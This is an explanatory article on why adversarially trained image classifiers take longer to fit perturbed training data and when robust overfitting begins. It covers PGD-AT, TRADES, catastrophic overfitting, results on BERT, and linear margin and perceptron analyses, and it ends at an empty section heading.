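# Why adversarial examples take longer to fit than clean data, and when robust overfitting begins

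## Adversarial training and the two kinds of training error

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on images that an attack algorithm has altered very slightly, so that this same network tends to misclassify them. These training runs are odd in two ways. The network usually needs many more passes over the data to fit the altered images than it would need to fit unaltered ones. Its accuracy under attack on unseen images also often peaks long before it fits the training data, then falls for the rest of the run. Most of the controlled measurements come from image classifiers studied between 2020 and 2023, many of them on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes.

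### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input with a small, bounded perturbation chosen to make the model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early demonstration in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that would maximise the network's prediction error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of the data.

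*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires much less computation. FGSM uses backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. In one test, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

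The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change is measured with a norm, usually the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the standard ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some experiments instead use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, often with a radius of 128/255.

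The training objective that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a finite training set it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation and ℓ is the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on each image. The outer minimisation is training, which finds the weights that give the lowest loss under those perturbations. When ε is zero, this reduces to ordinary, or clean, training.

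The loss has many local maxima around each image, so the inner problem could be hard to solve. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Training can therefore use one attack run per image. A worse perturbation may still exist, but the results suggest that gradient-based searches seldom find one.

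### One update of PGD-AT

The attack in question is projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to FGSM in small repeated steps; PGD-10 takes ten of them. Adversarial training that minimises cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, on PGD examples goes by the name PGD-AT. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (radius 8/255, ten steps of 2/255, batches of 128 images), a single update goes like this:

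1. Draw a random starting perturbation for each image, with every colour value between −8/255 and +8/255.
2. Run the perturbed images through the network, compute the loss against the true labels, and backpropagate to the pixels. Move each colour value by 2/255, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the loss rises.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. With the ℓ∞ norm this is just clipping: a perturbation of +7/255 that takes an upward step lands on +9/255 and comes back to +8/255.
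4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps. The weights stay frozen throughout.
5. Hold the finished perturbations fixed, compute the loss on the perturbed images, backpropagate to the weights, and take one optimiser step, exactly as in clean training.

In symbols, with step size α and learning rate η, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

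and step 5 is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(10)}),\,y)$, averaged over the batch. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 between one end of the allowed interval and the other, so a bad starting point doesn't trap the attack. The perturbed images then go in the bin. When the same photographs come round again, the attack computes new perturbations against the new weights.

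Step 5 assumes that a descent step using the gradient at the worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, even though that perturbation shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem guarantees this for continuously differentiable functions and exact maximisers. Real networks have kinks, and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues could only support the assumption empirically, by observing that the loss on adversarial training examples fell consistently over training.

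### How TRADES differs

The main alternative to PGD-AT is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts: the error on clean inputs, and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES has one loss term for each:

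$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is clean cross-entropy. The second penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images. This second term doesn't use the true label, so the attack inside TRADES maximises the change in the network's output, whether or not the original output was correct. The attack can't start at the clean image, because the difference is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a little Gaussian noise.

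The weight 1/λ in TRADES controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. PGD-AT has no such weight. It trains the model directly on the labels of perturbed images, while TRADES fits the labels on clean images and trains the model to make similar predictions on perturbed ones. A fitting time measured with one method therefore may not apply to the other.

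### Which error, on which data

An epoch is one pass through the training set. For CIFAR-10, with 128 images per batch, that is 391 weight updates. Clean error is the share of unperturbed examples that the network misclassifies, and robust error is the share of examples it misclassifies after an attack has perturbed them. One can measure either on training or test data, so robust training error is robust error on the training set.

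Measured robust error depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. The measured error is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, and final evaluations often tighten this bound with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks.

Three comparisons are easy to mix up here, and the same paper has test figures for all of them, from one wide residual network architecture:

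| Training | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 95.2% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 87.3% |
| Adversarial | Perturbed by PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The drop from the first row to the second is the accuracy on ordinary inputs lost through adversarial training. The drop from the second to the third is the accuracy an attacker can still remove after the network has trained against attacks. People who say that adversarial examples take longer to fit are comparing the first and third rows, but on the training set. They mean that an adversarially trained network takes longer to fit perturbed training images than a clean-trained network takes to fit clean ones.

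An adversarially trained network also has a clean training error, but it is a poor proxy for the robust training error. The attacker can always choose a perturbation of zero, so, as Zhang and colleagues note, true robust error can never be lower than clean error. A network can therefore classify almost all of its clean training images correctly while still misclassifying many of their perturbed versions.

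Near-zero training error means the model misclassifies at most a few per cent of the training examples, though there is no agreed cut-off. Fitting time is the number of epochs needed to bring training error below a chosen level. It is meaningless unless that level is stated, because the last few per cent can take a large part of the run.

### Robust overfitting

Two more pieces of vocabulary come from the way people run these experiments. Learning-rate decay is a scheduled reduction in the size of the optimiser's steps. Rice and colleagues used a piecewise schedule on CIFAR-10, with sudden drops: a learning rate of 0.1, divided by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, over 200 epochs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust error on held-out data, and the final checkpoint is the model at the end of training. (For their final figures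 Rice and colleagues average the last five epochs, which smooths out some noise, and they pick the best checkpoint on the test set itself unless they say otherwise.)

Robust overfitting is a lasting rise in robust test error while robust training error keeps falling. Its onset is the epoch after which the rise begins.

In the CIFAR-10 run that opens Rice and colleagues' paper, robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate decay, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Clean test error fell slightly between the same two checkpoints, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone who tracked only clean accuracy would have concluded that the extra epochs were helping.

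This was a surprise because in clean training, deep networks can often reach zero training error, in effect memorising the whole training set, with no apparent harm to their accuracy on new data. The standard advice was to train a large network for as long as possible. Saving the best checkpoint was also common practice in clean training, but that checkpoint tends to be the last one or close to it.

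Double descent seemed to give the advice theoretical support. In double descent, test error improves again once a model grows past the size it needs to fit its training data, and longer training looks like another way of adding complexity. Rice and colleagues tested this by varying the width of their networks. Very wide networks did reach lower robust test error, but at every width the final checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one. So under adversarial training, larger networks and longer training have different effects, although double descent treats them as much the same.

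### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Robust overfitting is easily confused with catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when a network trains against a single-step attack such as FGSM. Researchers have tried these attacks because PGD takes a lot of computation. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that single-step training can work but sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, a term the paper introduced. Accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses almost at once, while the network still resists the single-step attack it trains on.

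*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the collapse most closely so far. Pan trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at radius 8/255, and accuracy against PGD-10 on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 across three random seeds. In a rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches, the drop took about 75 batches, and clean accuracy rose as it happened. The cosine similarity between the direction of the single gradient step and that of a PGD-10 attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The step was no longer in a useful direction, so the network was effectively training on clean images.

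Robust overfitting is slower and much milder than catastrophic overfitting, and it doesn't require a weak attack. Rice and colleagues distinguish the two by running a strong attack on the training images. A network with catastrophic overfitting fails this test, whereas one with robust overfitting does very well and gets worse only on new images. The two can also occur separately. When they reduced the FGSM step size to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting disappeared, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training.

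Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting and ordinary overfitting all involve networks that suddenly become very confident about particular training examples. They may well have this in common. But a collapse within one epoch under single-step training doesn't show how long PGD examples take to fit, and the dates of catastrophic and robust overfitting shouldn't be compared. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start alone can move the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

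### Epochs are not compute

An adversarial epoch contains as many weight updates as a clean one, but each update costs far more. Every PGD step needs a complete forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore puts the cost of training with K steps at K+1 times that of clean training, which makes eleven passes for PGD-10 against one for a clean update. (Some papers say ten, because they leave out the last pass.)

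Lin's timings on a single RTX 4090 graphics card closely match this count. An epoch took 11.0 seconds with FGSM, 16.4 with two PGD steps and 59.1 with ten. These use two, three and eleven passes respectively, which works out to about 5.4 or 5.5 seconds per pass. At that rate, 200 clean epochs would take about 18 minutes, compared with about 3 hours 17 minutes for 200 epochs of PGD-10 training.

Epoch counts can also mislead when a method changes what an epoch contains. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces computation by training on each batch m times in a row, using each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights, and dividing the number of epochs by m. A run therefore makes as many weight updates as an ordinary run with m times as many epochs.

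With PGD-10, each epoch takes eleven times as much compute as an epoch of clean training. This factor comes from the attack alone and would apply even if adversarial examples were as quick to fit as clean ones. If a network also needed four times as many epochs to reach the same training error, the two factors would multiply, and training would take 44 times the compute.

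## How many more epochs adversarial examples need

The factor of four in that last calculation was only an example. Measuring the real factor would require training one architecture twice, once on clean images and once on perturbed ones, with the same dataset, augmentation and learning-rate schedule. None of the studies discussed here reports fitting times for such a pair of runs. They do report training accuracies for adversarial runs, and one of those runs is long enough to put a lower bound on the fitting time.

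*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) comes closest to comparing how long clean and adversarial examples take to fit. The researchers trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using PGD-AT at radius 8/255 and lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 30 and to 0.001 at epoch 60. The networks did not reach zero error on the perturbed images, although earlier work cited in the paper found that networks of these sizes can fit clean CIFAR-10 images completely. The paper doesn't give a ratio of epochs, because it relies on that earlier work for the clean result and shows the adversarial results only as curves.

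Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, did the runs needed to compare clean and adversarial fitting times under the same training settings. They varied only the attack, from a radius of zero, which is clean training, up to 20/255, but they measured robust overfitting rather than fitting time. Rice and colleagues plotted robust training error at each epoch and released their training logs and code, so someone could probably find the adversarial fitting time for such a comparison without training anything new.

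### A thousand epochs on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues also did the longest run, training a PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with PGD-10 at radius 8/255. They used the piecewise learning rate schedule of Rice and colleagues, with drops at epochs 100 and 150, but trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200. This took about three days and 14 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

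By the end, the network had trained on a thousand perturbed versions of every training image, and its robust training accuracy (100% minus robust training error) had climbed to 94.67%. It still misclassified just under 2,700 of the training images under a PGD-10 attack.

Even with a cut-off as loose as 5% error, this run takes more than 1,000 epochs to fit. The paper gives no fitting time for clean data, but if a hypothetical clean run on the same schedule needed 100 epochs to get below 5%, the adversarial run would take more than ten times as long.

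The learning rate schedule probably accounts for some of the delay. For 850 of the 1,000 epochs, the learning rate was a hundredth of its starting value, so the weights moved slowly. Without any decay, robust training accuracy levelled off at a lower value, but a schedule in between might gain the last few per cent of accuracy much sooner. The figure of 1,000 epochs is therefore specific to this network and schedule.

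### Larger networks get further

CIFAR-100 has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on it with PGD-AT for 200 epochs in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*. A ResNet-18 reached over 99% accuracy on clean training images and 85% on perturbed ones. A WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers ten times the usual width, reached 100% on clean images and 99% on perturbed ones.

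The 99% and 85% both come from the same adversarially trained ResNet-18, not from separate clean and adversarial training runs.

The wider network, WRN-28-10, still misclassified about 500 training images under attack, compared with about 7,500 for the ResNet-18. Its robust test accuracy was only slightly higher, at about 24% compared with 22%.

Xu and colleagues also looked at which images the networks were slow to fit. They call a training image atypical if removing it from the training set lowers the chance that the network classifies it correctly by more than 15 percentage points. About 40% of CIFAR-100 training images are atypical. After 200 epochs, the ResNet-18 had roughly 80% robust accuracy on these images and 85% overall, which implies about 88% on the rest. The atypical images were harder to fit, but they made up only a little over half of the images the network failed to fit.

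Network size mattered less in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, where a large increase in parameters lowered robust training error only by a small factor. Those runs were half as long, and their learning rate had fallen to 0.001 by epoch 60, so the larger networks may have had too little time to reach a much lower error. The datasets also differ.

Lack of capacity can't be the whole reason for the slow fit, though that paper's explanation is that even very large networks lack the capacity for adversarial data. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation (data augmentation, weight decay or dropout). With both PGD-AT and TRADES, it reached almost 100% accuracy on clean and on perturbed training images. With TRADES, it did so even when they replaced the true labels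 with random ones. A WRN-28-10 therefore has enough capacity to fit the whole perturbed training set. The thousand-epoch run suggests that a ResNet-18 can fit most of it, given enough time.

The table shows the image results. Every network in it was trained on images perturbed at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and both accuracy columns are for training images.

| Study | Network and data | Run | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, perturbed images |
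|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18 and others, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT, 100 epochs, decays at 30 and 60 | – | Short of 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT, 1,000 epochs, decays at 100 and 150 | – | 94.67% |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT, 200 epochs | Over 99% | 85% |
| Xu and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT, 200 epochs | 100% | 99% |
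| Dong and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT and TRADES, no explicit regularisation | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

### Radius, augmentation and weight decay

Adversarial examples are harder to fit when the perturbation radius is larger. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 at radii from 1/255 to 16/255, again for 100 epochs. Small increases in the radius raised the robust training error considerably. At 16/255, even the error on the clean versions of the training images barely reached zero. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training failed altogether at radii above 16/255, so past some radius a network may never fit its adversarial examples.

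A network that has nearly fitted its training set at one radius can still be far from fitting it at a larger one. After a thousand epochs, Wang and colleagues' network misclassified only about 5% of its training images when they were attacked at the radius it had trained on. A stronger attack, with 20 steps at radius 16/255, succeeded on 34.86% of the training images. The same attack had succeeded on 78.38% at epoch 60, before the first decay.

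A larger radius adds more difficulty to some images than to others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) scores each training image's difficulty by the average size of the error in the network's output, which approximates the size of the gradient that image produces. Adversarial training raised the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. As the radius grew, the networks also seemed to learn more of the hard images by memorising details that don't carry over to new data. This is consistent with the results for atypical images in CIFAR-100. The last few per cent of training error probably take so long to remove because a large share of the remaining images were hard to begin with.

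Augmentation probably lengthens fitting, because random crops and flips change each photograph from one epoch to the next. The network has to fit many versions of each photograph, and the attack perturbs whichever version comes up. However, the evidence covers only whether networks fit their training data, not how fast. Dong and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, using several combinations of augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and found that none made much difference to the network's ability to memorise adversarial examples.

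Ordinary amounts of regularisation seem to leave the final fit roughly unchanged, but extreme amounts can prevent a complete fit. Rice and colleagues tried a wide range of weight decay strengths, and also cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training image. Settings strong enough to remove robust overfitting constrained the network so much that it learned poorly. We can't tell how much of the gap between Dong and colleagues' near-perfect fit and Wang and colleagues' 94.67% comes from weight decay, which only Wang and colleagues used, because their network was also much smaller.

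The usual training schedules often end before the network has fitted its data. The TRADES paper describes a 100-epoch run with learning rate decays at epochs 75 and 90. When Rice and colleagues repeated it, the networks had not converged by the end, but they did converge on the 200-epoch schedule. A high final training error in a published run may therefore just mean that the run was short.

### Pretrained language models fit within a few epochs

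Language models are a clear exception. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, took BERT-base, a model already trained on a large body of general text, and trained it further to classify sentences as positive or negative. Their dataset, SST-2, has about 67,000 training examples averaging 17 words. They trained for 100 epochs using three adversarial training methods designed for text (FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT), each with ten attack steps.

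With all three methods, the robust training loss fell to about zero within the first few epochs. To check that BERT had fitted the perturbed data, Zhu and Rao ran PGD-10 attacks on the training set from new random starting points. Under FreeLB and TAVAT, the loss stayed small and the accuracy high. InfoBERT did somewhat worse, and its loss rose slowly as training went on. They saw much the same pattern on AGNEWS, a dataset of news articles in four categories, and with DeBERTa-v3-base, a more recent model. These are single runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the results agree across two models and two datasets.

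Robustness on unseen text did not improve. The robust test loss rose from the early epochs until the end of the 100-epoch run, whereas on CIFAR-10 robust test error first falls for about a hundred epochs. Weight decay didn't stop the rise at any strength from 0.01 to 100. Very high dropout made the loss fall, but only by making the model bad at the task.

The BERT setup differs from the image experiments in several ways. Most obviously, BERT is pretrained, so it begins with features that already suit the task, while the CIFAR networks start from random weights. Sorting short sentences into two classes is also arguably easier than sorting photographs into ten or a hundred.

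The attack is different too. Words are discrete, so a gradient-based attack can't change them slightly, as it can with pixels. It perturbs the embeddings instead, the vectors that represent the words inside the model. Zhu and Rao allowed perturbations with a norm of up to 1 but used steps of 0.01. If each step has that length, ten steps cover only a tenth of the allowed distance, whereas in the standard CIFAR-10 setting ten steps are enough to cross the whole allowed interval. When Zhu and Rao ran the attack for more than ten steps on the training set, accuracy fell sharply, as one would expect if the extra steps could still enlarge the perturbation. The model may have fitted quickly partly because the attack was weak.

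Adversarial training did not make BERT-base robust to word changes. Under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words, BERT-base without adversarial training kept 7.0% accuracy on SST-2. Adversarial training with FreeLB raised this to 8.9% and with TAVAT to 14.6%, while InfoBERT lowered it to 6.3%.

Zhu and Rao attribute the fast fit to overparameterisation, where the model has far more parameters than it needs for the data. That can't be the full explanation, because the image networks are also overparameterised and still fit slowly. Their experiment changed pretraining, attack strength and task together, and an experiment that varied them one at a time would help explain the difference.

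*On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) studies prefix-tuning, which freezes the language model's weights and trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input. Adversarial training needed fewer epochs than ordinary training to reach a given clean accuracy. This is a weaker exception than BERT because it concerns clean accuracy rather than robust training error. It also didn't save time, since 20 epochs of adversarial prefix-tuning took as long as 100 epochs of the ordinary version. Stopping adversarial training at 20 epochs gave slightly better robustness than continuing to 100.

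### Which settings the claim describes

The evidence that adversarial examples take longer to fit comes from image classifiers, mostly residual networks trained from random weights against a ten-step ℓ∞ attack with a radius of about 8/255. In that setting the effect is hardly in doubt, since it appears on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and grows with a larger radius or a smaller network. The number of extra epochs is much less certain. One ResNet-18 can need over a thousand epochs to get below 5% error on CIFAR-10, while a WRN-28-10 reaches 1% in two hundred on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

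The claim doesn't hold for all adversarial training. The difference must vanish as the perturbation radius approaches zero, because the perturbed images become the clean ones. The claim also seems not to hold at all for pretrained language models with small perturbations to the embeddings, and image classifiers that start from pretrained weights might behave more like BERT than like a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

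## Smaller margins and more complex decision boundaries

Adversarial examples get harder to fit as the perturbation radius ε grows and as the network gets smaller. The simplest explanation for both patterns is that adversarial training requires a more complex decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Clean training only has to put each training image on the right side of this boundary, while adversarial training has to put the whole ball of allowed perturbations around the image there too (a cube, with the ℓ∞ norm). If two images from different classes are a distance D apart, a clean boundary can cross the gap between them anywhere, but a robust boundary has to stay at least ε away from both, which leaves a strip of width D − 2ε.

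The balls therefore take up part of the margin, the distance from an example to the boundary. They may also make the boundary more complicated, since it has to bend around balls instead of points. A linear classifier isolates the effect of the margin, because its boundary is flat with or without an attack.

### One example and a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with weights w and a single training example x with label +1. Let u be the unit vector along x, so that x = γu and the margin is γ. If the weights start at zero, they only grow along u, so w = su. The exponential loss on the clean example is then $e^{-s\gamma}$.

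An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of ε does the most damage by pushing x straight towards the boundary, which cuts the margin to γ − ε. Write m for the usable margin: m = γ for clean data and m = γ − ε under attack. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = m\,e^{-ms}, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,e^{ms} = m^2, \qquad \text{loss}(t) = e^{-ms} = \frac{1}{m^2 t + 1}$$

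The loss reaches 0.01 at t = 99/m², so halving the usable margin makes training take four times as long. The table gives this time for γ = 0.1, along with a bound for the perceptron algorithm on data whose inputs have length at most 1.

| Radius ε | Usable margin | Time to reach loss 0.01 | Perceptron mistake bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.10 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 39,600 | 441 |
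| 0.08 | 0.02 | 247,500 | 2,916 |

The slowdown factor is (γ/(γ − ε))², which grows without limit as ε approaches γ. An ℓ∞ attack can reduce the margin to zero at a much smaller radius because it changes every input value at once. It reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values in u. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, that sum can be as large as 55.

This example has two weaknesses. The classifier classifies the whole ball correctly as soon as s is positive, so only the loss falls slowly, not the training error. The comparison also assumes the same learning rate for both runs. The loss curve is flatter under attack, so gradient descent could safely take larger steps, and at ε = 0.05 quadrupling the learning rate would cancel the delay. In a real training set, the examples with the largest inputs limit how high the learning rate can go.

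### The perceptron bound

The perceptron avoids both problems, because we can count its mistakes and it has no learning rate to tune. It starts with w = 0, goes through the examples one at a time, and changes the weights only when it gets one wrong, by adding yx to w. Suppose every input has length at most R, and some unit vector u separates the classes with a margin of at least γ. Then:

1. Each mistake raises w·u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w·u ≥ kγ.
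2. Each mistake raises ‖w‖² by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The first term is zero or negative, because the perceptron got the example wrong, so ‖w‖² ≤ kR².
3. Since w·u can't be larger than ‖w‖, we have kγ ≤ R√k, and therefore k ≤ (R/γ)².

An ℓ2 attack of radius ε can lengthen an input to R + ε and cut its margin to γ − ε. The same three steps then give

$$k \le \left(\frac{R+\epsilon}{\gamma-\epsilon}\right)^2$$

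With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound rises from 100 mistakes on clean data to 441 at ε = 0.05. Every epoch before the final one contains at least one mistake, so the bound also limits the number of epochs.

The proof uses only the lengths and margins of the examples, so it holds for any sequence of perturbed examples. An attacker could watch the weights and choose a new perturbation every time, and the bound would still be 441. So in this case the bound grows because the margin shrinks, and not because the examples change during training. (The longer inputs contribute too, but only about 10% of the increase from 100 to 441 times over: a factor of 1.1, against 4 from the margin.)

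This is only an upper bound, though, and the perceptron may make far fewer mistakes. In the earlier single-example case, R and γ are both 0.1, so the bound at ε = 0.05 is nine mistakes, but the perceptron makes only one, whichever perturbations the attacker picks. A larger bound is therefore consistent with slower fitting but doesn't prove it.

### Adversarial training can find the right direction sooner

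Other work on linear classifiers seems to show the opposite. Li and colleagues reported at the ICLR conference in 2020 that adversarial training can speed up the convergence of the weight direction on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier can classify without error. Charles and colleagues, in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), showed that standard gradient methods may need exponentially many iterations to reach a large margin. Adversarial training in general may also need that many, but with gradient updates it converges quickly to large-margin classifiers.

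The direction of w alone determines the boundary of a linear classifier without an offset. Once the classifier separates the data, making w longer lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Gradient descent on separable data also tends to turn w slowly towards the direction with the largest margin, although the loss contains no explicit term for this. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias.

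The single example can show how adversarial training makes the loss fall more slowly while turning the weights toward u faster. Here γ is still 0.1, but the weights start with length 1 at a right angle to u. In clean training the gradient always points along u, so the part of the weights perpendicular to u never shrinks. The weights turn toward u only because the part along u grows, and it grows logarithmically with time. At t = 9,900 the loss is 0.01 and the weights are still 1.24° away from u.

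Under attack, the loss becomes $e^{-\gamma a + \epsilon\|w\|}$, where a is the part of w along u. The extra term penalises the length of w, so training shrinks the sideways part while a grows. If ρ is the length of w and θ is its angle to u, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \text{loss}\cdot(\gamma\cos\theta - \epsilon), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\,\text{loss}\cdot\frac{\gamma\sin\theta}{\rho}$$

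Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and gives ρ sin θ = (tan(θ/2))^{ε/γ}. The left-hand side is the component of the weights perpendicular to the direction from which θ is measured, and it now goes to zero as θ does.

With ε = 0.05, the robust loss at t = 9,900 is about 0.039, roughly four times the clean loss at that time, but the adversarially trained weights are only 0.007° from u. Clean training would need t > 10³⁶⁰ to get that close, which illustrates the scale of "exponentially many iterations."

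The results are compatible because they are based on different comparisons. The adversarial run is slower when its robust loss is compared with the clean loss of a clean run. Charles and colleagues compare how soon each method finds a large-margin classifier, and adversarial training finds one sooner. Even in this small example, the clean-trained classifier has a robust loss of 0.10 at t = 9,900, well above 0.039.

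Charles and colleagues left non-separable data for later work, and neural networks add another difficulty. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) point out in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that a formula directly gives the worst perturbation for a linear model, which makes its adversarial training much like standard training. Neural networks have no such formula, and their decision boundaries can curve.

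### How large a network robust fitting needs

The best theoretical account of the more complicated boundary comes from Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They consider two classes of inputs with D dimensions and N training examples, and make three assumptions:

- The inputs are bounded.
- The two classes lie more than 2ε apart, so that balls around examples from different classes never overlap and a perfectly robust classifier exists. Earlier measurements on image datasets support this assumption.
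- Some network whose size is polynomial in D classifies clean data almost perfectly but fails under attack.

Under these assumptions, Li and Li prove that a ReLU network with about N × D extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can have almost no clean test error and almost no robust training error. Their network outputs each training example's label inside the ball around that example and uses the clean classifier everywhere else. It memorises each ball separately, using roughly D parameters per ball. On new images, it is as easy to attack as the clean classifier.

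A classifier that is also robust on new data can need far more parameters. Li and Li prove that for some distributions satisfying all three assumptions, the robust test error of any ReLU network stays above a fixed constant unless the network has at least exponentially many parameters in D. This is a worst case, and robustly classifying natural images may take far fewer parameters.

These theorems establish which functions a network of a given size can represent, but not how long gradient descent takes to find one. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million. A WRN-28-10 has far fewer weights, yet it fitted the whole perturbed training set in Dong and colleagues' experiments. So although the construction is sufficient, gradient descent evidently finds a solution with fewer weights.

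The "law of robustness" also concerns capacity. Bubeck and Sellke proved, under certain conditions on the data, that fitting it smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all, again on the order of N × D. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this law to robust generalisation, using squared loss. One of their lemmas shows why smoothness helps with fitting:

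$$\text{robust training loss} \le \left(\sqrt{\text{clean training loss}} + L\epsilon\right)^2$$

If a network fits the clean data exactly and Lε, its Lipschitz constant times the perturbation radius, is 0.1, its robust training loss can't exceed 0.01. But a function this smooth may not be able to fit the data, especially if the labels are noisy. More and colleagues recover a known lower limit on L of order N^{1/D}, and find that for functions with small loss, the limit also depends on the radius. For CIFAR-10, N^{1/D} is about 1.004, so the basic limit hardly restricts an image classifier. Neither this limit nor its 2026 extension gives a number of training steps, so they don't directly show how fast a network fits adversarial examples.

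Li and Li trained 34-layer wide residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at radius 8/255. Robust training accuracy rose with width, from 64.19% for the narrowest network to 79.82% at twice that width, 97.37% at five times and 99.57% at ten times, which leaves about 215 training images misclassified. But every network trained for the same number of epochs, so we can't tell whether the narrow ones had reached their limit or were just learning more slowly.

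On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training at radius 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) failed for a small convolutional network at up to eight times its base size. The trained network predicted the same class for every image, for a robust training accuracy of 11.7%. At twelve times the base size, robust training accuracy was 99.3%. Clean training produced an accurate classifier even at the small sizes. More epochs would probably not have helped the small networks, because their predictions had become constant.

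### How long training takes to get there

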